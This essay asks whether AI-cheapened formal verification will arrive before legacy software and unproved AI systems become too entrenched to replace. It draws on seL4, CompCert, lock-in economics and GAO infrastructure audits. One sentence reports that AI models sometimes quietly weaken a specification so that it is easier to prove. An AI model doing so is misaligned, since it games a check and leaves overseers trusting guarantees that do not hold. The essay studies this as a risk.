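# Whether affordable verification will arrive before unverified AI systems and legacy software are too entrenched to replace

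## What a software guarantee is and what it used to cost

Formal verification means using a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification on every input the proof covers. The specification states precisely what the program must or must not do. For decades this was specialist work. The proofs took far more work than the programs, and nearly all the software that banks, hospitals and power stations rely on went into service without them. AI systems can now write many of these proofs, and the cost is falling. But organisations are still building unproved software and unproved AI systems into places where replacing anything is slow and expensive.

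### One small program and its proof

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its developers explain it with a program of a few lines that finds the whole-number square root of a number N. The specification requires the result r to satisfy r² ≤ N < (r+1)². For N = 10, r must be 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The program sets r to 0, adds 1 while (r+1)² ≤ N, and then returns r.

Dafny cannot confirm that the program meets the specification unless the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Here the invariant is r² ≤ N. It holds at the start because r is 0 and 0 ≤ N. A pass happens only if (r+1)² ≤ N, so r² ≤ N still holds after r goes up by one. The loop stops only when that condition is false, meaning N < (r+1)². The invariant and this last fact together make up the specification, so the proof covers every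 whole number from zero upwards without anyone running the program.

If the programmer types < instead of ≤ in the loop's test, the verifier rejects the program, because the loop's stopping then guarantees only that N ≤ (r+1)², which is weaker than the specification. The faulty version goes wrong only on perfect squares (it returns 1 for N = 4). There are a thousand of those between one and a million, so a test with a random number from that range misses the fault 999 times out of 1,000. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and although a sensible tester would try 4 and 9 here, most real programs don't have such obvious inputs to check. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that got through extensive design reviews, code reviews and tests.

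The proof has its own weak points. If the specification leaves out its second half, N < (r+1)², a program that returns 0 for everything will pass. Dafny's whole numbers also have no upper limit, whereas a processor's usually do. If someone copies the loop into C with 32-bit unsigned numbers and runs it on the largest of them, 4,294,967,295, the loop's test is always true and the program never stops. The solver that Dafny uses to find the proof, the compiler that turns the program into machine code, and the chip must also be correct. Everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it should is called the trusted base. A guarantee, properly stated, is a proved property together with the assumptions under which it holds.

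Some tools keep the trusted base small on purpose. In proof assistants such as Rocq (known as Coq until recently), Isabelle and Lean, people or programs can hunt for a proof in any way they like, because a small separate program, the proof checker, can go over every step of the result. What sits outside the proof can still fail. The essay *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a version of the common zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems is that for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing gives back the original. (Taken alone this is weaker than it looks, since a "compressor" that changed nothing would satisfy it too. The proofs also cover the compression format.)

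In the essay's experiment, an AI agent tested the code without being told that anything about it had been proved. It used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it breaks. After about 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the proved code but two faults elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code under every compiled Lean program, which calculated a buffer's size by adding 24 to the requested length. For lengths close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to about 23 bytes, and the program then tried to read vastly more than that into the buffer. The other was in lean-zip's archive-header parser, for which nobody had written a theorem. It crashed on a 156-byte file whose contents had a declared size of several exabytes.

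### Three strengths of guarantee

The easiest guarantee to get is memory safety, the absence of errors such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory already released. C permits such errors, and attackers often exploit them. A programmer can get most of the way to memory safety by choosing another language, such as Rust. Rust's compiler rejects programs that break its rules about which part of the code owns which piece of memory, and according to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, this prevents many classes of memory error before the program runs. The guarantee is incomplete because Rust also lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for the safety of those blocks themselves. Memory safety also doesn't ensure that a program's answers are right, so a square-root program written entirely in safe Rust can still return 7 for every input.

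A stronger guarantee is that a particular program will not crash on any input in a stated range. Each program needs its own proof, but the specification can be short. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Anthropic's model Claude has produced such proofs, each under stated conditions, for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. The guarantee does not cover whether the output is correct, so an image decoder that never crashed but turned every photograph into a black square would still meet it.

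Full functional correctness closes that gap because it means the program does what its specification describes and nothing else. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and that all other software depends on. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, wrote an abstract description of the effect of every request a program can make of the kernel, a more detailed description beneath it, and the C code beneath that. They then proved that every step at one level matches a permitted step at the level above. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes or loops forever, and that nothing a user program passes to it can subvert it, even if the program is buggy or malicious. The proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct.

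Klein and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. But they argue that the specification is much simpler (a third of the size of the C code when both are in the same notation), so people can reason about it faster and check more easily that it describes what they wanted.

Compilers are a neater case because their specification is easy to state: the compiled program must behave as the source program does. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy proved this for most of CompCert, a C compiler for critical embedded software. He points out that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified. The theorem covers only the programs that CompCert does compile, so ordinary testing has to check whether it compiles the useful ones.

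### What the proofs cost

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C. Its proof came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, by Klein and colleagues' count. Several people shared the work, and the design and correctness proof took a little over four years, from April 2005 to July 2009, according to a longer paper by Klein and his co-authors (2014).

The headline figures need other adjustments, some up and some down. The proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, leaving 11 for seL4 itself, and the team thought a similar kernel would need only 6. Some sources give a figure of 25 person-years, which includes designing and writing the kernel. A post on the seL4 mailing list suggests that this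 figure may be the source of a claim that verified development costs 25 times as much as development with no checking. In the 2014 accounts, the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took 20.5, about nine times as many.

Klein and his co-authors put the total at $362 for each line of code. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, which gives less assurance than proof. (The 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which the later paper calls a typo.) Proof is cheaper by that comparison, but hardly any software goes through that kind of certification. Most buyers would have compared the cost of proof with that of a conventional build, which a standard cost model puts at 4 person-years for seL4, or about $64 a line at the same rate.

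The extra money paid for a proof that uncovered 144 bugs in the C code. Early users of the kernel and engineers adapting it to another processor had found 16 others before work on that proof began in earnest. The comparison favors the proof, because the kernel had seen only light use. Still, many of the 144 were typos or misreadings of the specification, and many could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

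Changes cost money too, because every change to the code reopens part of the proof. A new request that bundled several existing ones took a day to design and build and less than a week to prove. Another change, which sped up replies between programs, touched under 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that much of the rest of the proof depended on. This expense continues for as long as a verified system keeps changing, but verification also saves the work of fixing implementation bugs, normally a steady share of the total. The 2014 paper lists a further 2 person-years for checking the compiled binary, which shrinks the trusted base by removing the need to trust the compiler.

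CompCert took less work. Leroy reports 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years of effort, spread over five calendar years. The correctness proof took up 76 per cent of the lines, and the compiler's own algorithms 14 per cent. By the time of Leroy's 2011 talk, *Verifying a compiler*, the totals had reached 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. In 2009 the parser, assembler and linker were still unproved, and Leroy listed them among the things a user had to trust. Other researchers later tested CompCert with random programs and found bugs in its unproved front end but none in the proved optimisation passes, according to the essay on lean-zip.

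At these prices, most developers who skipped proof were acting rationally. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs was lower than the expected cost of the proofs that would have removed them. He adds that users bear much of the cost of bugs, which gives developers even less reason to pay for proofs. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that software failures in the United States cost $1.56 trillion in 2022. Such estimates are rough, but only a very large error would make the true figure small. Hand-written proof never spread widely enough to reduce these losses noticeably. Even for Rust's standard library, where volunteers and companies were working together, the growth in hand-written contracts (specifications attached to single functions) levelled off around October 2025 with only a small fraction of the library covered, according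 to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*.

AI agents can now do some of the proof work that experts used to do by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how an AI coding agent proved one pass of a compiler correct, producing about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the author, an expert, several months by hand. The time saved can't be generalised from this one case, because the agent was adapting a technique the author had already published, and the author stepped in when it got stuck. Even so, going from months to four days is a big drop, and writing proofs is the work that made seL4 so expensive.

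### Two meanings of unverified AI

People who worry about unverified AI may have either of two different things in mind. One is code that AI has written and nobody has proved correct. The methods above apply to such code unchanged, as lean-zip shows, because a proof about a program doesn't depend on who wrote the program. Kleppmann argues that proof suits language models unusually well, because if a model makes up an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. But a checker can only confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, not that the theorem is the one people wanted, so somebody still has to read the specification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes quietly weaken the statement to make it easier to prove.

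The other worry is about the behaviour of the AI model itself. The specification for a square root fits on one line, but nobody has a complete specification for answering a stranger's question well or running an office's correspondence without doing harm. Without one, there is nothing to prove the model's behaviour against, however cheap proofs become.

People can prove only narrower claims. FlashProve, a prototype by Anthropic and academic and industrial partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply, so a customer can tell if the provider has swapped in a cheaper model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Generating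 the proofs also took about 72 times as much computing per GPU (the chips that run such models) as running the model. The proof shows which model produced the reply, but not whether the reply is true or safe to act on.

The remaining option is to prove properties of the ordinary software around the model. If an AI agent can order payments, a small program between the agent and the bank can block any payment above a limit. That program has a one-line specification, and someone can prove it correct without understanding how the agent decides what to buy.

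Proof is getting cheaper for ordinary code and for the software around AI models, but more unproved code and more AI agents go into service all the time. It is unclear whether guarantees will become affordable while these systems are still easy to change, or only once replacing them costs more than anyone will pay. In the latter case, what a late guarantee can still do matters a good deal.

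## The argument that late guarantees will not matter

The case for pessimism about late guarantees has four premises:

1. Systems that organisations build into their operations stay there for a long time.
2. Proof becomes affordable only after a great many of those systems are in place.
3. Adding a guarantee to a system already in use is expensive.
4. A guarantee on part of a system leaves the rest open to attack and accident.

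If all this is true, most of the software that matters will be too expensive to change by the time proof becomes cheap. Cheap proof will then make little difference unless somebody requires guarantees early.

The argument depends on each of its premises. If organisations replaced their systems every few years, a late proof would go into the next version. If operators could prove old code in place, its age wouldn't matter much. If a few proved parts could block the worst attacks, nobody would need to prove the rest. So a critic has to refute only one premise to weaken the conclusion, though perhaps only for some kinds of software.

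The argument also has a gap, because organisations keep buying new systems and the four premises don't rule out buying proved ones. The pessimist therefore has to show that old choices also constrain new buyers. Economists have a theory of how that happens, but the worry about timing first came up in an argument about AI safety.

### The 2024 exchange

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, August 2024) criticised *Provably Safe Systems*, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and co-authors. Both papers proposed mathematical proof as a defence against dangerous AI, and their examples included a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

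The fourth of Dickson's five challenges was that advances in AI, up to and including human-level AI, probably wouldn't help much until it was too late. He accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but he thought the harder work was describing the physical world precisely enough to have something to prove. He estimated that human experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping without getting close to such a description. Human-level AI would add more experts of the same kind, so he expected real help only from superintelligence, if at all, and by then the threats would have arrived.

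Omohundro, a co-author of both papers, agreed in the comments that this was "our biggest challenge", but for different reasons. He blamed the shortage of people who know formal methods, and a profession that had resisted them since Alan Turing published a proof about a program in 1949. His example of the result was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update to security software for Windows caused over $10 billion in damage. He also wrote that society was unlikely to replace its power grid controllers, train network controllers, phone system or voting machines until some big event forced it to, and he wanted detailed designs ready for that day.

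Dickson and Omohundro meant different things by "too late". Dickson meant that the dangers would come before the proofs. Omohundro thought insecure systems would stay in place even when something better was available, which is closer to the four premises. But he allowed that a disaster can make people pay for a replacement they had recently refused, and the pessimist has to account for this exception. Another commenter doubted that designs were the bottleneck and thought people would be persuaded if someone showed them that proof was possible, not too costly and useful to them personally.

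The exchange predates AI-written proofs of deployed software, such as the no-crash proofs that Claude produced for open-source libraries. Those proofs undercut the fourth challenge for ordinary code, since the help came without superintelligence. They do not affect Dickson's main objection, which concerns proofs that a machine will do no harm in the world. He never doubted that people could prove things about code, and he recommended that they continue.

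In a later comment, after the release of the AI models R1 and o3, Omohundro answered that doubt by changing the specification. He argued that nobody has to simulate a human body to make a DNA synthesiser safe, because a biosafety board can list the permitted sequences and a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the machine can refuse everything else. The people who write the list then make the difficult judgement, and the part that needs proof is small. But this doesn't solve the timing problem. By Omohundro's own account, today's synthesisers let anybody make anything, so somebody would still have to fit gatekeepers to the machines laboratories already own, or replace them.

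### Why early choices last

The typewriter keyboard is the standard example of a choice that lasted after the reasons for it had gone. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who kept rearranging the keys to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs without typebars couldn't jam in that way, and some had more sensible layouts. One had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines started offering QWERTY as well.

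David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Typists learned it on QWERTY from the start, so a machine was worth more if its layout matched what they knew. David calls this technical interrelatedness. Every new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better buy, and every new machine made the layout a better thing to learn (economies of scale). The investment in skill was also nearly irreversible. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists couldn't easily learn a new layout, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. This is path dependence, in which today's choice depends on earlier ones, including some that no longer have any justification.

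Software often meets the same three conditions. Programs exchange data in agreed formats, staff and suppliers learn the common product, and years of records pile up inside it. The economic-history article *Path Dependence* describes a further obstacle for railways, which are reluctant to change their track gauge unless their neighbours change too. A railway therefore has to coordinate with them as well as pay for the track.

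Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how small accidents can settle a contest of this kind. His earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), explains the steps more simply. Users own obsolete machines, and when a machine wears out, its owner must choose technology A or technology B and then keeps it. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose in random order. Each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because experience improves it. A user who would get value a from A with no other adopters gets a + r × n once n people have adopted it, where r is the value each earlier adopter adds. The formula for B has the same form.

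Suppose, with invented numbers, that technologies A and B compete, each user values their preferred technology 9 points more than the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 points to its value. While the lead is four adopters or fewer, the leader's bonus is at most 8 points, so everyone follows their own preference. If users are equally likely to prefer either technology, A's lead rises or falls by one at random. But once A is five ahead, its bonus is 10 points, and even users who prefer B choose A. From then on, A's lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this threshold as a point of no return. From an even start, one technology reaches it after 25 users on average, and a head start of two adopters gives A a 70 per cent chance of winning.

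In the model, delay also raises the subsidy needed to revive B. At a lead of five, a subsidy of just over 1 point brings B's supporters back. At a lead of fifty, it takes more than 91 points to win them back and more than 109 to win over everyone else. Arthur concludes that small subsidies do nothing for a technology the market has shut out, while large ones drive out the dominant technology.

The result depends on the bonus continuing to grow. If the improvements run out, the two technologies can share the market. Arthur also admits that the most common real case fits none of his formal models. In that case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions at the time. By the time the conditions change, users and the surrounding equipment have adapted to it, and better alternatives can't get started. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and Britain's narrow railway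 gauge. Unproved software looks a lot like these, because skipping the proof made sense when proofs cost as much as seL4's did, and that price has since changed.

The comparison with keyboards is flawed in one important way, however. A typist who changes layout has to relearn the keys, but users of a proved program may have nothing to learn, because it can in principle behave exactly like the unproved one it replaces. Farrell and Klemperer's (2007) survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, explains that switching costs and network effects tie customers to a vendor when products are incompatible. This gives the vendor power over those customers, and companies compete for that power beforehand with introductory offers and low prices. A supplier therefore has a reason to sell an unproved system cheaply now, and less reason to pay for a proof once its customers can't easily leave. Farrell and Klemperer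 think that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favour policies that promote compatibility. For software, that would mean interfaces that let a customer install a proved part and keep everything else.

### When a user will switch

The decision to switch comes down to four quantities. Let b be the yearly benefit of having the guarantee and h the number of years over which the user counts it. Let V be the cost of the proof. Let K be every other cost of switching, such as new equipment, moving the data, retraining and downtime. The user switches when

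b × h > V + K

Suppose a water company is considering replacing its unproved control system with a proved one. It expects the new system to save $1.6 million a year in outages and emergency repairs, and it plans five years ahead, so the benefit is $8 million. If the proof costs $6 million and the rest of the switch costs $4 million, the total is $10 million and the company keeps its old system. If AI cuts the cost of the proof to $0.5 million, the total falls to $4.5 million and the company switches. But suppose that by then the old system has spread through the company's operations, and the rest of the switch costs $9 million. The total is then $9.5 million, and the company keeps the old system. Even a free proof wouldn't change that, because the rest of the switch alone would cost more than the $8 million benefit.

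What matters, then, is how fast V falls compared with how fast K rises. Suppose the cost of the proof halves every year while the other costs grow by $1 million a year:

| Year | Proof, V ($m) | Other costs, K ($m) | Total ($m) | Switch for a benefit of $8m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4 | 10.0 | No |
| 1 | 3.0 | 5 | 8.0 | No |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7 | 7.75 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | No |

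The company has about two years in which switching pays. If it doesn't consider switching in that time, it will have no reason to buy a proof later, even though proofs will be cheaper than ever. Something similar happened with keyboards. By the mid-1980s, the Apple IIc had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to something very close to the Dvorak layout, which its supporters considered faster. Changing layouts no longer had any hardware cost, but typists still had to retrain, and David doubted that many would switch.

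But the pessimist can't treat K as fixed. It is high here because the company is replacing a whole system. Verifying the code it already runs, or replacing one component, could cost far less, and then the same cheap proof would be worth buying. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that retrofits are expensive.

The long life of control systems also supports the view that late guarantees will matter. If these systems stay in service for twenty years, the proved replacement will too. Saving $1.6 million a year for twenty years is worth about $13.6 million today, discounted at 10 per cent a year, which is more than the $9.5 million cost. The company in the example refuses only because it looks no further than five years ahead. Many real organisations plan this way, but short-term planning is a different problem from entrenchment and may have different remedies.

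### Whether harmful lock-in is rare

*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives much the same test in terms of game theory. Unless the discounted gain from the new technology exceeds the switching cost, staying with the old one is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody does better by switching alone. The paper describes this equilibrium as inefficient, but economists disagree about whether it is.

The best-known objectors, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputed the keyboard story itself in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. If that figure is right, employers passed up an easy profit for decades. David's explanation is that an employer who paid for the retraining could lose the typist to a competitor. Liebowitz and Margolis argued more simply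 that the figure is wrong. They found the Navy study badly controlled and suspected that August Dvorak, who held a patent on the layout, had been involved in it. They also pointed to a 1956 government study that found no case for retraining. Kay (2013) gives them some support in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, finding that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to their designers' problems. That vindicates the original choice, but it doesn't show that the layout is still the best one on a machine with no typebars.

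Liebowitz and Margolis made the general argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). People often regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew, but Liebowitz and Margolis don't count that as a market failure. To count, a better option must have been available at the time, and people must have been able to know it was better and had a practical way to adopt it. They argued that such cases are rare because somebody can usually make money by preventing them. For example, the owner of a better technology can cut prices for early users or pay for their retraining, and recover the expense later.

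Liebowitz and Margolis agree that people stay with old technology, so their objection does little to weaken the premise that systems persist. But they think people are usually right to stay, and the water company that refuses to spend $9.5 million to gain $8 million is not making a mistake. Their objection challenges the last step, from "late guarantees will change little" to "somebody should require them early". If most lock-in does no avoidable harm, an early requirement may cost more than it saves.

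David had said from the start that his story was only an illustration and couldn't show how much of the world works that way. In a later paper, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, he argued that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than the critics presume and usually quite different. Arthur explains that good evidence would be scarce even if harmful lock-in were common, because a technology that loses early never gets the development that might have shown its worth. He thinks steam cars might have been better than petrol ones, and cites a 1970 NASA study that found a steam car need be no heavier or more expensive to fuel than a petrol car. But this makes the claim that harmful lock-in is common very hard to test, since one would expect little evidence whether Arthur or Liebowitz and Margolis were right.

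Software offers a better reply than keyboards do. The market remedy works only if someone can collect the gains from switching. Kleppmann pointed out that users bear much of the cost of bugs, and users have no easy way to pay a supplier for preventing failures. Suppose the water company's outages also cost its customers $0.6 million a year, which the company never has to pay. Over five years the total benefit of switching is $11 million, well above the $9.5 million cost, but the company still refuses because its own benefit is only $8 million. This is harmful lock-in that somebody could remedy, and it arises because other people pay for part of the damage. How common it is depends on how much of the damage falls on outsiders, which is probably a lot for water, power and hospitals.

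### Acting before the effects are known

Even if early requirements are worth having, the people who write them may not know enough to write good ones. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century British Royal Commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

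The Collingridge dilemma applies only partly to ordinary code. Programmers have known for decades that C programs write past the ends of buffers, but they lacked an affordable way to rule these errors out. If AI provides one, a regulator or a large customer can ask for memory safety in new systems without forecasting their social effects.

Collingridge advised worrying less about improving forecasts and more about keeping technologies easy to change. For the water company, that means keeping K low from the start by buying systems whose parts it can replace separately. This helps even a buyer who can't get a proof today, because it keeps a later proof worth having. It may be the best anyone can do for AI models, where the dilemma applies in full because nobody has a complete specification of how they should behave.

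## How long legacy software stays in critical infrastructure

The pessimist's first premise is that organisations keep their systems for a long time. The best public records come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For its *Information Technology* (2025), auditors asked 24 agencies to each name the three systems they most needed to modernise. They scored the resulting 69 systems on age, supplier support, security, cost and other attributes, and picked the 11 worst. Those 11 were about 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Seven had known security holes that could be fixed only by modernising the system. The table lists seven of the 11.

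| What the system does | Age (years) | Oldest hardware (years) | Modernisation due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manages defence contracts | 60 | 2 | No plan |
| Processes taxes | 59 | 1 | No final date |
| Supports clinics and patient records | 55 | 1 | 2035 |
| Processes taxes (a second system) | 51 | 0.5 | No final date |
| Supports radiation monitoring | 51 | 16 | December 2028 |
| Manages aeronautical information | 31 | 16 | 2030 |
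| Supports certain dams and power plants | 23 | 23 | August 2027 |

Agencies buy new computers and move old programs onto them, so some of the oldest systems run on the newest machines. The programs also contain code of different ages. Tax rules change often, so a 59-year-old tax system must contain recent code as well as code from the 1960s. New systems also depend on old code, because programmers build them on older libraries. The compression library lean-zip was new and largely proved correct, but an experiment found two faults, one of which was in the older Lean runtime it runs on.

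A system, its code and the flaws in that code can therefore have very different ages. The system's age shows how long its owner goes between chances to buy a verified replacement. The code's age matters because a rule about new code, such as "write it in Rust", doesn't change old code. The older a flaw is, the longer people have had to find it.

### Ages and replacement dates

The 11 systems can't show how long software usually lasts, because the auditors gave extra points for age. An inventory of the tax service's equipment is more useful. In 2023, about 33 per cent of the service's applications counted as legacy, compared with only 8 per cent of its hardware, and some of those applications were 64 years old. Bernardi and colleagues cite a life expectancy of 25 years for large systems in general, with almost half the money spent on them going to finding and fixing bugs.

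Another measure of persistence is how long a system stays in use after someone decides to replace it. In 2019, agencies named the 65 systems that most needed modernising. By February 2025, according to GAO, they had finished 28, including three of the ten that the auditors considered most critical. If agencies keep finishing the same fraction of the remaining systems each year, half of the 65 will be done about seven years after the list appeared, and half of the critical ten after about eleven. The real pace may be slower, since agencies probably finish the easier systems first.

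The clinical system in the table was on the 2019 list of ten. Its modernisation date has since slipped by five years to 2035, when the system will be about 65. A Social Security system that was 45 years old in 2019 was still at least two years from modernisation in 2025. The dam and power plant system was also on the list, and its hardware was as old as the system both times. Old hardware is a particular problem in industrial control, where software is often tied to one machine. Banks and hospitals also keep old systems and devices, but they don't publish inventories like these, so claims about how long theirs last are harder to check.

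Air traffic control has been slow to modernise, though some recent progress has been fast. After an ageing system failed in January 2023 and halted departures across the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assessed all 138 of its air traffic systems. It rated 51 unsustainable and another 54 potentially so, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024). The auditors found 17 especially worrying. One was 50 years old, but another was only two, so age alone doesn't show which systems are in trouble. The FAA planned to finish modernising 13 of the 17 between 2030 and 2035, and had no investment under way for the other four.

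The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been trying to modernise air traffic control since the 1980s. It had spent just over $14 billion on its NextGen programme by the end of fiscal year 2022, and projected that the programme would cost government and industry at least $35 billion through 2030, GAO reported. In 2025 the government announced a faster plan, and Congress provided $12.5 billion. The plan brings new voice radios forward by nine years, and its first phase should end in December 2028, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026).

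By May 2026 the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines with fibre. In November the government said 68 per cent of the copper network had been replaced, according to *US flight shutdown exposes deepening air traffic network crisis* (2026). This fits Omohundro's view that a big enough event can make people pay for replacements they had put off. But cables are easier to replace than software. The new software for tracking aircraft belongs to the second phase, which has no start or completion date. The head of the FAA told Congress that the first phase alone will cost $16 billion, according to AVweb's *Bedford* (2026).

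### Why owners keep old systems

Agencies most often blame a lack of money. The Department of Defense planned in 2015 to modernise its 60-year-old contracts system, but never did because other priorities came first. The department responsible for the clinical system blamed funding for the five-year delay. Agencies also don't have to plan for replacing old systems. In 2016, GAO recommended that the White House budget office make them identify systems that need replacing, and nine years later the office still hadn't done so.

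Buying new systems takes years even when there is money. GAO found that eleven FAA projects took an average of four years and seven months to set their cost, schedule and performance targets. After planning, FAA projects can take an average of more than 12 years to complete. At that pace, a project that began in 2026 would finish in about 2043. If proof became affordable in 2031, the FAA would already have set the project's targets and might have to reopen them to require it.

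Replacing old software also requires somebody who understands it. Agencies wrote many of these systems in COBOL, a business language from the 1960s. Few programmers now know it, and those who do can charge more. Wallach, who manages a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aims to translate C into Rust automatically, points out in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that old code often lacks good tests. If the old code is the only record of what a program should do, it is hard to define an equivalent program, and a team needs strong evidence before it gives up code that works.

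Wallach cites one industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion. That is $1,000 a line, nearly three times what seL4 cost per line, including its proof. The estimate is rough, and seL4 was a small, new program, but the comparison suggests that rewriting old software may cost more than proving it correct. In the water company's decision, K would then be the larger cost, and cheaper proofs wouldn't reduce it much.

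Vendors no longer support any of the hardware or software in the dam and power plant system or the radiation monitoring system. The FAA gets some spare parts from online auctions and makes others with 3D printers.

Operators also have to keep the service running while they change it. On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures from US airports for more than four hours after its old communications network failed. Unnamed sources told CBS News that an update had caused the network to restart and crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Three days later, officials were still considering user error, an installation problem and a faulty router (EconoTimes, *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). If the sources are right, the outage shows why operators are nervous about changing such a network, although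 leaving it alone is also risky. Separate planning adds to the danger, because GAO found that nobody had combined the 11,389 project schedules in the first phase of the FAA's programme, so several teams may disrupt the same site at different times.

Smaller changes can be difficult too. When government inspectors found that the FAA's most important systems lacked required security controls, the agency answered that many would need major modifications or new purchases, according to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds*. Under safety rules, a regulator may also have to review a medical device or an aircraft system again after a significant change. A proof could eventually make that review easier, but only if the regulator accepts it as evidence.

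Attempts to replace legacy software can fail. Since 2001, the Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times to modernise its health records system, and it abandoned the first three attempts over planning, cost and delay. It began the fourth in 2017 and had installed the new system at five medical centres by April 2023, when it paused because veterans and clinicians complained. The department later resumed, but GAO reported in 2025 that users at those five sites were still generally dissatisfied. An owner who expects a replacement to go like this has a good reason to keep a working system, regardless of how much verification costs.

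### Flaws that disappear from maintained code

Long lifetimes would matter less if old software became safer with age. This seems to have happened in Android, Google's phone operating system. The Android team began to prefer memory-safe languages for new code around 2019 but did not rewrite the old C and C++, according to Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here’s why*.

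Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 per cent over six years (Google, 2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20 per cent in 2025. Because the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by more than three quarters, their falling share can't be explained only by other kinds of flaw becoming more common.

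Google's explanation, which Arghire quotes in SecurityWeek, is that flaws "decrease exponentially" once programmers stop adding new ones. The arithmetic is the same as for radioactive decay. If a program starts with N₀ flaws and half of those remaining disappear every h years, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life, not the water company's planning period. If h is four years, 1,000 flaws fall to 500 after four years and 250 after eight.

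The formula assumes that no new flaws arrive. With a half-life of four years, engineers remove about 16 per cent of the flaws each year, or 160 of the first 1,000. If other programmers add 160 new ones a year, the total stays at about 1,000. If those programmers switch to a language that prevents such flaws, the same repair work brings the total down to 250 in eight years. In Android, a fall from 223 to 50 in five years would mean a half-life of about 2.3 years. But those figures are counts of flaws reported each year, which track the number remaining only if people keep searching equally hard.

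Android's experience weakens the pessimist's argument more than it weakens the premise about long lifetimes. Android kept its old code, and a guarantee on the new code still removed most memory-safety flaws. Google also found writing new code in Rust worthwhile for other reasons. Engineers had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent 25 per cent less time reviewing them, according to The Hacker News. Engineers may have chosen easier tasks for Rust, which would exaggerate the difference. Memory safety is also the weakest of the common guarantees, so the Android figures can't show that full proofs of new code would be similarly worthwhile.

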